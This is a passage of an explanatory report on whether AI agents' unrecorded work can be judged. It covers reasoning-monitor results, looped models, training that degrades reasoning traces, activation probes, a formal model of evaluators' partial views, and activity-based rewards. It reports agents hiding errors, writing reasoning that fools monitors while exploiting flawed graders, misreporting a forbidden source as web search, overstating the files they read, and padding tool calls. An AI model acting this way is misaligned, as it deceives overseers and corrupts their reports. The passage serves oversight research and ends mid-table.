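OpenAI found that Astra wrote less reasoning than Sol, more often left it empty or nearly empty, and often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. In most of the tests OpenAI examined closely, the two models were about equally easy to judge when their reasoning was equally long. But in a test with health questions, a planted opinion changed Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion, and longer reasoning did not fix this.

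The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the estimate is even roughly right, a reasoning monitor would miss some work in Astra that it could have read in Sol.

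Action-only monitors did better on Astra than on Sol. In two tests, this was because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint it had used. OpenAI counts those gains as real improvements. An operator who can't obtain an agent's reasoning may get some of the benefit of reading it by asking the agent to state what it relied on, although such a statement is a self-report.

Even reasoning that looks complete may not be what produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe models that settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. They also describe cases in which a model needs to generate the text to compute, but the words do not reflect the computation. Researchers test for the first problem by planting hints, and for the second by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. A monitor that rewarded Agent B for five persuasive pages without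 such tests could be rewarding an explanation written after the work was done.

### Models that loop

Looped models could move more of the work out of the text. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped model passes it through some or all of them several times before writing the next token, so it computes more without writing more. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* says Astra uses a small amount of looping. OpenAI attributes little of the loss of monitorability to it. The commentary argues that greater capability alone does not explain so large a drop.

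Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, 2026) tested the effect directly with Ouro, a family of small ByteDance models whose number of loops researchers can adjust. The larger Ouro model they used has 48 layers, so four loops make it as deep as a 192-layer model. In five of their eight tasks, they included the correct answer in the question, presented as a user's guess, and had a monitor judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged using it.

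The score compares how often the monitor noticed the guess with how often the guess must have mattered. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with the guess and 40% without it. At least half of its successes with the guess are then due to it. If the monitor flags 30% of all the successes with the guess, the score is 30 divided by 50, or 60%. The score is capped at 100% and doesn't penalize extra flags, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 100%. These results therefore don't measure false alarms either.

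When the researchers told the smaller Ouro model to conceal the guess, its score on logic problems fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight, and its score on science questions fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. Engineering showed a smaller drop, and the other five tasks showed no consistent decline. The reasoning did not get systematically shorter, so length does not explain the change. Because the model was instructed to conceal the guess, these results show that extra loops can make concealment possible, but not whether looped models do it unprompted.

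Another result bears more directly on activity logs. In three tasks, the added material was a condition the answer had to take into account. As the number of loops increased, the reasoning-only monitor's score stayed roughly the same, while the action-only monitor's score dropped significantly. One sentence in the paper says the action-only monitor also read the reasoning, but this is probably a mistake, because the monitor that read everything showed no such drop. On these tasks, an operator watching only actions would have missed evidence that was still in the reasoning.

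Looping did not make models harder to monitor in general. Wang and colleagues compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. It averaged 81% when nobody asked it to conceal anything, compared with 67% to 77% for the others. The models also differed in training data and ability, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of looping.

### What happens when training scores the reasoning

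A developer who can monitor a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise bad reasoning during training. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties push a model to hide its bad intentions rather than change its behaviour. The model could then keep taking the same shortcuts while its reasoning looked better, which would mislead anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone.

The reasoning text can also become less informative when nobody penalises it. Anwar and colleagues trained small models on three kinds of task with flawed grading. In one, the grader accepted any negative number as a correct answer to a maths problem. In another, the model had to translate a theorem into the proof language Lean, but the grader checked only whether the result compiled, so a meaningless statement could pass. On both tasks, models rewarded only for their grade learned to write reasoning that looked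 genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply, and adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse. On the third kind, a set of coding tasks, the added reward reduced cheating at first, but the model then learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to cheating.

In the Lean task, the final text scored a perfect 4 for legibility and just under 1 for coverage. A reviewer who skimmed it would have found it easy to follow and might not have noticed that most of the reasoning was missing.

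Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding reasoning for being informative about the output. The model attempts each task 16 times. For each output, the training program compares its probability given its own reasoning with its average probability given the reasoning from all 16 attempts. If these are 40% and 5%, the reasoning made the output eight times as likely. A larger ratio earns a larger reward, up to a cap, and generic text that would fit any answer earns no reward.

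With this reward, coverage in the Lean task rose to about 2.5, and the model cheated less but did not stop entirely. It stopped cheating on the coding tasks and never cheated on the maths problems. The reward had a side effect when the researchers gave a larger model a prompt explaining that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. With this prompt, 55.1% of the model's reasoning texts repeated the answer at least twice, compared with 3.8% under the standard prompt. Another model reviewed the runs and found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of them, but some of the reasoning was evidently written for the evaluator.

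These results limit how an operator can credit Agent B for its reasoning. Giving B credit because its reasoning looks diligent is harmless in a one-off review. But if a developer turns that credit into a training reward, the model learns to write reasoning that looks diligent, and the reasoning becomes weaker evidence of what the model did. Developers who want to keep the reasoning useful have to use it for alarms and investigations but leave it out of most rewards.

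### Who gets to read it

Most operators cannot monitor an agent's reasoning on their own, because the providers that bill them for hidden reasoning tokens also withhold the text. Summaries are an unreliable substitute. When the AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. An operator who relied on them could miss the same work that the activity log misses.

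The provider can read the reasoning on the operator's behalf. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced monitoring for misaligned behaviour in all outside use of Astra that involves tools, in parallel with the company's internal system. This helps with serious misconduct, but an operator cannot learn from an absence of alarms whether an agent spent seven minutes on the right bug.

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies, access to the raw text of their models' reasoning. They accept that developers have reasons to withhold it from everyone else, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Developers participating in a pilot risk assessment have already shared their models' raw reasoning with METR.

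Davies and Bearman also ask developers to publish how much better a monitor performs when it sees the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report some version of this, but their tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. A shared test would be more useful to operators if it also reported each monitor's false alarm rate on honest runs.

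### Monitors that read activations

Some monitors do without text. As a language model runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that it passes on to the next. A developer can record these numbers for runs with a known property and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise it. The probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability.

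*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to compare probes fairly with monitors that read text. The researchers cut a chain of thought after each sentence, let the model continue from that point, and label the continuation safe or unsafe. Text monitors predict the label from the question and the words so far, while the probe predicts it from the activations at the last token. Both face the same cases, and one measure weights safe and unsafe continuations equally, so a monitor can't score well on it by flagging everything.

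OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating in response to Astra's results. Computation produces activations even when it produces no text, so a probe might detect work that neither an activity log nor a reasoning monitor can show.

Using a probe to credit honest work would be harder than using one to catch misconduct. Developers can collect labelled examples of unsafe continuations, but they would struggle to label when a model was making useful progress on a database bug. A probe also returns a probability without an explanation, so an operator has little to check when its result conflicts with the log. And a company that rents a model over the internet generally has no access to its activations, so it would have to trust the provider's reading of them.

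## The case for modelling what the evaluator cannot see

Some of an agent's work will go unrecorded however much an operator logs, and a reviewer with ten minutes will not read 3,000 lines. Supporters of a fourth position accept these gaps and want the scoring rule to account for them by modelling what the evaluator misses and what the evaluator assumes in its place.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recount an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball and judged its attempts. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped the ball. Training directly on that approval rewards the hand for hovering there. If the training program also had information about what the evaluators believed, it could infer that they valued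 grasping and reward that instead.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides the formal basis for this position. It analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of an AI system's attempts, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to score well with that model. Earlier theory assumed that the people see everything that happened, and the paper drops only that assumption.

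### From the run to the apparent return

In one example, an agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The evaluator reads only a log of what the commands printed. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, and a failed one prints an error. The agent can switch on verbose logging, but then a successful installation prints a long output that the evaluator would rather not read. If the log ends after Python, the agent has either installed NumPy silently or never tried.

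The model has five parts:

1. A run $s$ is the full sequence of states the computer passes through, such as Python installed, then NumPy installed, then finished.
2. The evaluator sees only the log $O(s)$, and two different runs can produce the same log.
3. After reading a log $o$, the evaluator gives each possible run $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o)$. In the NumPy example only one of these probabilities matters, the chance that a silent log means a successful installation. Call it the evaluator's trust, $t$.
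4. The true return $G(s)$ is the value of the run to an evaluator who knew everything that happened in it.
5. The apparent return is the value the evaluator expects after reading the log:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The same policy can produce different runs, because an installation may succeed or fail. $J(\pi)$ is the average true return over the runs $\pi$ produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average apparent return.

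Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator usually prefers the log with the higher apparent return but sometimes chooses the other. The probability of preferring log $o$ to log $o'$ is $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference in apparent return, $\beta$ sets how consistent the evaluator is, and $\sigma$ converts $\beta d$ into a probability. With $\beta = 1$, the evaluator prefers a log that leads by one point 73% of the time. With enough comparisons, a designer can infer the differences from these probabilities and so recover the apparent return of every run up to a constant. Ordinary reward learning uses this apparent return in place of the true return, so the agent is trained to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good its runs look.

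### Two kinds of error

An evaluator can rate a run too high or too low. The overestimation error $E^+$ and the underestimation error $E^-$ measure by how much:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, normally the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error, averaged over its runs and written $\bar E^+(\pi)$, is higher and it looks better to the evaluator. The definition requires no intention to deceive. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error, $\bar E^-(\pi)$, is lower but it is truly worse.

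Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. Going through the work in detail for the whole hour would leave the advisor better informed about it, but with no time to help the student plan. Kraemer's mindless clicking was also overjustification.

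The central theorem connects the two failures to training. Suppose that a given run always produces the same log, and that RLHF finds a policy with the highest possible apparent return. If this policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the learned policy must, compared with the truly best one, show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so $E^+ - E^-$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

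$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so its apparent performance minus its true performance is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the learned policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. If it has more overestimation, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since it also looks better. If it has less underestimation, it meets the definition of overjustification, since it is also worse.

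This argument doesn't depend on language models or software, so it applies widely. Because it is so general, it doesn't show how often either failure occurs or how much harm it does. Both depend on the task and the evaluator's beliefs.

### A silent installation

In the NumPy runs that Lang and colleagues report, an attempted installation succeeds half the time. A successful one earns 5 points, or 4 with verbose logging, and a failed one loses 1 point. Every policy in the table installs Python first, so the table leaves out Python's own value.

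| What the agent does after installing Python | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with standard logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Standard logging has the highest true value, at $\tfrac12 \times 5 - \tfrac12 \times 1 = 2$ points. But an evaluator with 10% trust values a silent log at only half a point, so standard logging appears to be worth $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 - \tfrac12 \times 1 = -0.25$. The agent therefore learns to log verbosely, giving up half a point of real value to prove that it did the work. This is overjustification, and it reduces the average underestimation error from 2.25 to zero.

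At 90% trust the agent learns to skip NumPy. It receives 4.5 points for a silent log despite never doing the work, which is deceptive inflation. Formally this policy also counts as overjustification, because the underestimation error falls from 0.25 to zero. That label fits badly, since the agent has revealed nothing and the error disappears only because no silent successes are left to underrate.

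The agent switches from verbose logging to skipping when $5t$ exceeds 1.5, which means when trust exceeds 30%. Lang and colleagues also ran simulations with other levels of trust and other penalties for verbose logging, and the agent's choice matched the formula in all but four settings.

The agent does not learn standard logging at any level of trust. Skipping appears to be worth $5t$ and standard logging $2.5t - 0.5$, which is always less. Skipping produces the silent log every time, while honestly trying produces it half the time and an error message the other half. Lang and colleagues give a second example, with three possible actions, in which no rule for choosing between logs would lead RLHF to the best policy. Telling evaluators to be more generous or more suspicious cannot solve this kind of problem.

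Trust also moves the error from one kind of run to the other. A silent success scores $5(1-t)$ points below its true value, and a skipped installation scores $5t$ points above its true value. These errors always add up to 5 points, so raising $t$ to give more credit to legitimate unobserved work gives the same extra credit to work that nobody did.

The evaluator would judge correctly if they knew the agent's policy. Silence after Python always means success if the agent uses standard logging, but never does if the agent skips Python. Lang and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational evaluator who knows the policy and how the environment works rates every policy at its true average value. Real evaluators know neither in full, and training changes the policy while they are judging it. An evaluator might have learned 90% trust from honest agents, when that was accurate, and still hold it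 after the agent has learned to exploit it.

### An agent that is right to stop

In another example, an agent's task is to install a driver for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, the software that lets programs run calculations on the card. Sometimes the agent does best by stopping after the driver. CUDA normally prints a message whether the installation succeeds or fails, but the agent can write the command so that it discards error messages. If the log shows nothing after the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure.

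Once the driver is in place, a successful CUDA installation earns 10 points, a visible failure loses 5 and a hidden failure loses 6. In the first case that Lang and colleagues ran, the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. An attempt that leaves errors visible is worth 2.5 points on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. An attempt that discards errors is worth only 2 but appears to be worth 3.5, because the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent failure never happened. The agent therefore learns to hide its errors. It would learn to leave them visible only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

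In the second case the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the driver. The evaluator now assigns a 90% probability to a hidden failure when the message is missing, so stopping appears to lose $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ points. Trying the installation in full view loses 3.5 points on average. The agent therefore learns to run an installation that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

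This second case is closer to the usual worry about activity scores. An agent that answers an easy question from memory, or decides that a risky change is unnecessary, leaves the same empty log as one that concealed a mistake. If the evaluator is suspicious enough of empty logs, the agent learns during training to take visible but pointless actions instead.

### Putting the belief into training

Lang and colleagues correct the reward model by including the evaluator's beliefs in it. Ordinary reward modelling treats the evaluator's choice as a response to the run that took place. The corrected method treats it as a response to an average over all the runs the evaluator thinks possible, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. It then searches for true values that would explain the choices.

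They tried this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. They fitted the rewards to the evaluator's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs and then computed the best policy for those rewards. In each case, all ten training runs produced the same policy.

| Task | Chance that the installation works | Evaluator's belief when the log is silent | Ordinary training | Training with the belief included |
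|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Verbose logging | Standard logging, the best policy |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Skips NumPy | Standard logging, the best policy |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that a failure is hidden | Tries in full view | Stops, the best policy |
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that a failure is hidden | Hides errors | Hides errors |

In the NumPy cases, the corrected reward model finds the right values by comparing the evaluator's ratings. Trying to install NumPy without Python always fails visibly, and the evaluator rates this 1 point below doing nothing, so a failure is worth −1 point. The evaluator also sees runs where Python is installed and NumPy then visibly fails. Adding 1 point to the rating of those runs gives the value of installing Python and stopping there. At 10% trust, the evaluator believes there is a 10% chance that a silent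 log means NumPy was installed, and rates that log 0.5 points above the value of installing Python alone. Dividing 0.5 by 0.1 shows that a successful installation is worth 5 points. At 90% trust, the difference is 4.5 points, and dividing by 0.9 also gives 5.

The corrected training reached the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary training reached it in none. However, Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, because their theory predicts that the evaluator's choices are not enough to determine the best policy in that case. The theory explains only the two NumPy successes.

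### What the choices leave open

Even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not determine what the evaluator wants. A second theorem describes exactly what remains unknown. A return function $\tilde G$ would produce the same choices as the true one, $G$, if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ belongs to a set that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$. The first part of this expression contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever log they read. The second contains the returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The constant is harmless because it raises all policies equally. A change $G'$ can alter which policy is best without altering a single choice.

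In the CUDA example, a successful installation prints the same message whether or not the agent discarded errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely when they see that message, and success is truly worth 10 points in both. The evaluator would make the same choices if success were worth 20 points with errors discarded and 0 with errors visible, since the average is still 10. A reward model that learns the second pair of values will train the agent to discard errors. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the evaluator's choices lead to a worse policy than ordinary training does.

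Logging full commands is the simpler way to close this gap. The instruction to discard errors is part of the command, so an evaluator who saw the full command would not confuse the two installations. Modelling what the evaluator cannot see is more useful for gaps that no log setting would close.

In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, but a designer would still have to estimate the evaluator's trust. A third theorem covers small mistakes in that estimate. If there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is at most some sufficiently small $\rho$, the error in the inferred returns satisfies

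$$\lVert \tilde G - G \rVert \le \rho \cdot \lVert G \rVert \cdot Q,$$

where $Q$ is large when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish one set of returns from another. Halving the limit on the belief error also halves the limit on the error in the returns. That is reassuring in principle, but a designer needs to know how small is small enough.

In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator's trust is 10% and the designer assumes 20%. A silent log is worth half a point, and the program divides this by 0.2 instead of 0.1, so it values NumPy at 2.5 points. Standard logging then appears to be worth 0.75 points, verbose logging is still worth 1.5, and the agent goes back to overjustifying. The policy changes once the designer's figure passes 12.5%, an error of only 2.5 percentage points. If the evaluator's trust is 90%, no mistake in the estimate leads the agent to choose verbose logging or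 to skip NumPy. The repair is therefore most sensitive to errors in the estimate when evaluators distrust silence, which is also when agents with legitimate unobserved work need it most.

### Whose beliefs, and who knows the facts

To use the repair, a designer has to know what the evaluator believes. Beliefs vary between people, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody forms probabilities over every possible sequence of events inside a computer. They also cite earlier research showing that a learning system cannot infer both a person's values and how they make choices without further assumptions.

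For example, an evaluator with 10% trust who values NumPy at 5 points would rate the silent log half a point above skipping, and so would one with 50% trust who values it at 1. Their ratings of a verbose success wouldn't distinguish them either, if the second evaluator happened to enjoy long logs. A designer can rule that out by assuming that people dislike clutter, but the evaluators' choices alone do not prove that assumption.

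An operator might do better by measuring evaluators' beliefs directly. They could collect runs whose full history they know, show evaluators only the logs and ask what happened. This would be easy with a language model as the evaluator, because the operator could repeat the question thousands of times. The answers would become outdated as the agent or the evaluator changed, so the operator would have to repeat the exercise.

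A more basic difficulty is that the repair works only if the training program has the information the evaluator lacks. In the experiments, the program had data on whether the agent had installed NumPy or skipped it, so it could apply the corrected value to the right case. A developer who trains agents in a controlled environment often has such information, even if no reviewer has time to read it. An operator who rents a model does not have Agent B's reasoning, so even a perfect estimate of how much seven minutes of good reasoning is worth would not tell them whether B spent its seven minutes that way. The method is therefore best suited to work that someone recorded but the evaluator did not read, and it can't verify work that left no record.

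The model also excludes agents that report on their own work. Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment, and they set aside cases such as an AI asset manager that assures its client of gains while the investments lose value. Coding agents usually end with a message about what they did, and the agents that reviewed files for Smyth and colleagues often claimed to have read more than they had. A designer could treat the message as part of the environment, but would then have to specify how much the evaluator believes each sentence the agent might write.

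The examples are also tiny. The CUDA task has seven states, and the analysis compares six policies. Lang and colleagues kept them simple to isolate the cause of the failures, and they expect the same effects in larger systems with logs of thousands of lines. They also consider their model of human choice optimistic, because real people make less orderly mistakes, and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. That supports the warning about ordinary training more than it supports the repair, which relies on the same model to infer people's values from their choices.

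### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about entire runs with beliefs about features, the high-level properties that an evaluator cares about. Each run has some amount of each feature, and the evaluator forms a belief about that amount from the log. The true return is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by the amount present, and the evaluator's rating is the same sum calculated with the amounts they believe are present.

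Suppose an evaluator cares about whether an agent fixed a bug and whether it ran the full test suite. After reading one log, they are sure of the fix but only half believe that the tests ran, so they give it 7 points. After reading another, they are sure of both and give it 9. Going from half believing that the tests ran to being sure adds 2 points, so running them is worth 4 and fixing the bug is worth 5. The agent behind the first log therefore deserves 9 points if it ran every test and 5 if it ran none. If the training program knows whether the tests ran, it can replace the 7 with the right number.

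This works because the two logs give the evaluator different mixtures of beliefs. If every log made the evaluator believe in the fix and the tests to the same degree, the ratings would reveal only the combined value of the two. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed in. An operator could therefore improve the feedback by choosing logs that separate the features, for example by including some that show the tests did not run.

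Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the designer know the evaluator's features exactly. The designer can use a different set, as long as some linear formula translates it into the evaluator's features and fits what the evaluator believes about each log, a condition they call covering. For example, a designer who didn't know whether the evaluator thought in terms of "tests run" or "care taken" could supply many candidate features and let training find the right combination. This larger set can replace the true one if it leaves no ambiguity.

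The paper, which is theoretical, tentatively proposes taking the features from inside a large pretrained model, whose internal representations may already contain most of the concepts people use. Designers would then not have to list those concepts by hand. But larger sets of features need more varied logs to tell the features apart.

### Training language models under a partial view

Language models have shown behaviour like deceptive inflation in experiments. Lang and Forré cite one model that altered a file so that a simulated evaluator would believe the model had completed a checklist, and others that misled people who lacked the time or skill to check the models' answers and code.

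In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, as agents whose evaluator saw only part of what they did, and then tried to correct them. In one task, the agents answered factual questions and had access to a forbidden source that contained the answers. The ordinary reward did not take into account whether they used it. After training, all three models used the forbidden source in more than 99% of runs. In 5% to 15% of runs, depending on the model, they also claimed that what they found there came from a normal web search.

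Li and colleagues add a monitor that sees the complete run instead of modelling the evaluator's beliefs, which they doubt anyone can specify by hand for open-ended conversation. To accuse the agent of deception, the monitor has to identify the behaviour, quote the evidence and explain how it supports the accusation. A program checks that the quotations occur in the run, and a separate verifier model judges the explanation. A supported accusation rewards the monitor and penalises the agent, while an unsupported one penalises the monitor. Both keep training, so the monitor can adapt when the agent finds new ways to deceive.

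With this system, use of the forbidden source fell to 0.0% for all three models, and they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without that source. When Li and colleagues left the monitor untrained, the agents still used the source in 25% to 97% of runs, depending on the model. A smaller monitor, with 3 billion parameters, also worked when it supervised the largest agent.

The system can penalise honest agents if the verifier accepts a bad accusation. In the version Li and colleagues used for their main results, the verifier accepted 1.9% of bad accusations. When they removed the check on quotations, it accepted 50.6%, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time.

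Penalties for deception address only one of the two failures Lang and colleagues describe. In the NumPy example at 90% trust, skipping looks 2.75 points better than standard logging, so a reliable penalty larger than that would make the agent install NumPy. At 10% trust, the agent chooses verbose logging, which deceives nobody, so a monitor for deception would find none and the agent would keep producing long logs the evaluator does not want. Correcting that requires changing either what the evaluator believes about silence or how the training program interprets the evaluator's ratings.

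## Whether activity scores penalise legitimate work in practice

Correcting for an evaluator's distrust of silence is worth doing only if real evaluators mark silent work down. Arithmetic alone shows that some scores do. A score that counts tool calls, for example, gives Agent A ten times as much as Agent B for the same fix. The answer is less obvious when a person or a language model reads the log and forms an impression of it.

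The best evidence that activity scores penalise legitimate work would be a score that drops when the same work becomes less visible and nothing else changes. Most of the published evidence is weaker. It comes from comparisons of scores with success rates, experiments that reward or penalise agents for visible steps, and tests of AI judges.

### A judge of overthinking

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a score that is close to a measure of how much agents work out of sight. The study analysed runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. The abstract gives 4,018 runs and the results section 3,908. Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the record of each run and scored it from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from the computer. It had no information about whether the fix had worked.

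Agents received high scores when they kept planning without acting, issued several actions at once without waiting for the results, or stopped without checking. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. Each extra point on the score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among models trained to reason, and about 16 percentage points lower among the others.

The score also helped to choose between attempts. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of the bugs at low reasoning effort, which cost $400, and 29.1% at high effort, which cost $1,400. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, they solved 27.3% for $800. Choosing between the two attempts at random would have done no better than a single low-effort run.

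OpenAI withheld o1's reasoning, so the judge had to score its runs by their visible actions. Runs that seemed to rely on unseen reasoning failed more often, and an operator who scored them lower would have ended up with more working fixes. The result therefore supports some penalty on unseen reasoning.

The judge may still have treated good runs unfairly. Its instructions give a perfect 0 to a model that applies the same failed fix three times in a row, with the comment "Stuck in a loop is good." They give a 10 to a model that responds to an error by making two tool calls in one message. But they allow long planning if the agent then acts on it. Agent B reasoned for seven minutes before its first call and then made one call per turn, so it might have scored well.

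The link between scores and failures is also only a correlation. Smaller models tended to get higher overthinking scores, and small models fail to fix bugs for many other reasons. When o1 at high effort could use its built-in tool-call format, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, so some of what looked like overthinking may have been trouble with the interface. The score also did not simply track the amount of hidden reasoning, since o1 scored slightly higher at low effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43).

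Cuadron and colleagues published every run with its score, so other researchers could look only at runs that fixed the bug and check whether those with less visible activity still scored worse. That comparison would come much closer to measuring a penalty on equally good work. The scale still appears, nearly unchanged, in *ADORA* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models.

### Longer thinking and fewer calls

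All of those models are now out of date, and later research gives less reason to distrust an agent that thinks for a long time between calls. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compares agents that think briefly and call tools often with agents that deliberate and call them less. The deliberate agents performed better overall, and more than 70% of their tool calls succeeded, a substantially higher rate than for the frequent callers. This is also a correlation, but in the opposite direction. However, *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) notes that although stronger reasoning improves planning, too much can make a model abandon a correct answer.

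Visible activity can be a poor sign of useful work. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs by two sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models, on GAIA, a set of questions that require many steps and several kinds of tool. An AI judge labelled each tool call, and by its labels the agents could have skipped 68% of their calls without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Some agents repeated a call until they reached the limit of 20. The middle-sized model reached its limit in 15.6% of its test runs, and almost all of those runs ended in a wrong answer. Such loops would have received full marks under Cuadron and colleagues' instructions.

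### Paying for tool calls

Several teams have trained agents with rewards for visible steps. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes models that answer questions about images and can zoom in with a tool. In one version of the training, a correct answer earned 1.1 if the model had called the tool and 1 if it hadn't, so the reward systematically penalised correct answers reached without a visible step. Qwen2.5-VL learned to call the tool far more often, including on questions it could already answer, where the call sometimes led to a wrong answer. Qwen3-VL, which was already familiar with zooming, changed less. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a similar bonus quickly raised tool use, but pushing tool use to 100% brought only marginal gains.

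Rewarding a model for making the required calls can cause worse failures. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was given chemistry questions and earned credit for each required call, with no penalty for extra ones. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the model learned to make 18.33, half of them repeats. It made 98% of the required calls, but in 97% of cases it used up its budget without giving an answer.

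*ASTRA* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to use tools, compares three rewards. Suppose a task has $n$ parts, and the agent solves $\hat n$ of them with $c$ tool calls. Recall is $r = \hat n/n$, and precision is $p = \hat n/c$. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the agent made more and more calls until training broke down. When they rewarded precision alone, the number of calls fell sharply, and training broke down later. Training was stable with a combination of the two,

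$$\text{reward} = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

An agent that solves all four parts of a task in four calls earns 1, and one that needs twelve calls earns 0.5.

An AI judge may not prevent padding. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that if a judge looks for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, an agent can satisfy it by running the same test command several times. Its method therefore subtracts points for repeated commands and commands that do nothing, and never adds points for individual calls.

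In these experiments, agents learned to make the kind of empty calls that would raise Agent B's score. But the researchers chose the rewards, often to find out what would go wrong, so the results are little evidence of how many operators score agents this way. Rewarding only the outcome also caused a problem in *OpenReward* (2025), where agents that judged other models' answers searched too little. When they also earned credit for using tools, whether or not their verdict was right, they searched too much. The researchers settled on giving that credit only when the verdict was correct.

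### Charging for tool calls

Other developers penalise calls, which favours agents like B. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, reward a correct answer most when the agent reaches it with as few calls as possible. The model attempts each question several times. Let $m$ be the number of calls in one attempt and $n$ the smallest number in any correct attempt so far. If $n$ is at least 1, the reward for a correct answer simplifies to

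$$R = \sin\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right),$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. An attempt with $m = n$ earns 1. If Agents A and B were two attempts at the same question, B's four calls would earn 1 and A's 40 would earn about 0.28. When some correct attempt needed no calls at all, a different formula applies. With a limit of four calls, an attempt that makes one call then earns about 0.87.

Wang, Qian and colleagues multiply the reward for efficiency by the reward for a correct answer. When they added the two instead, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

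The table shows some results, along with later ones from Ye and colleagues, who applied the method to newer models. The first three rows compare the method with similar training that ignores the number of calls, and the last three compare it with the model before training.

| Model and test | Calls per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
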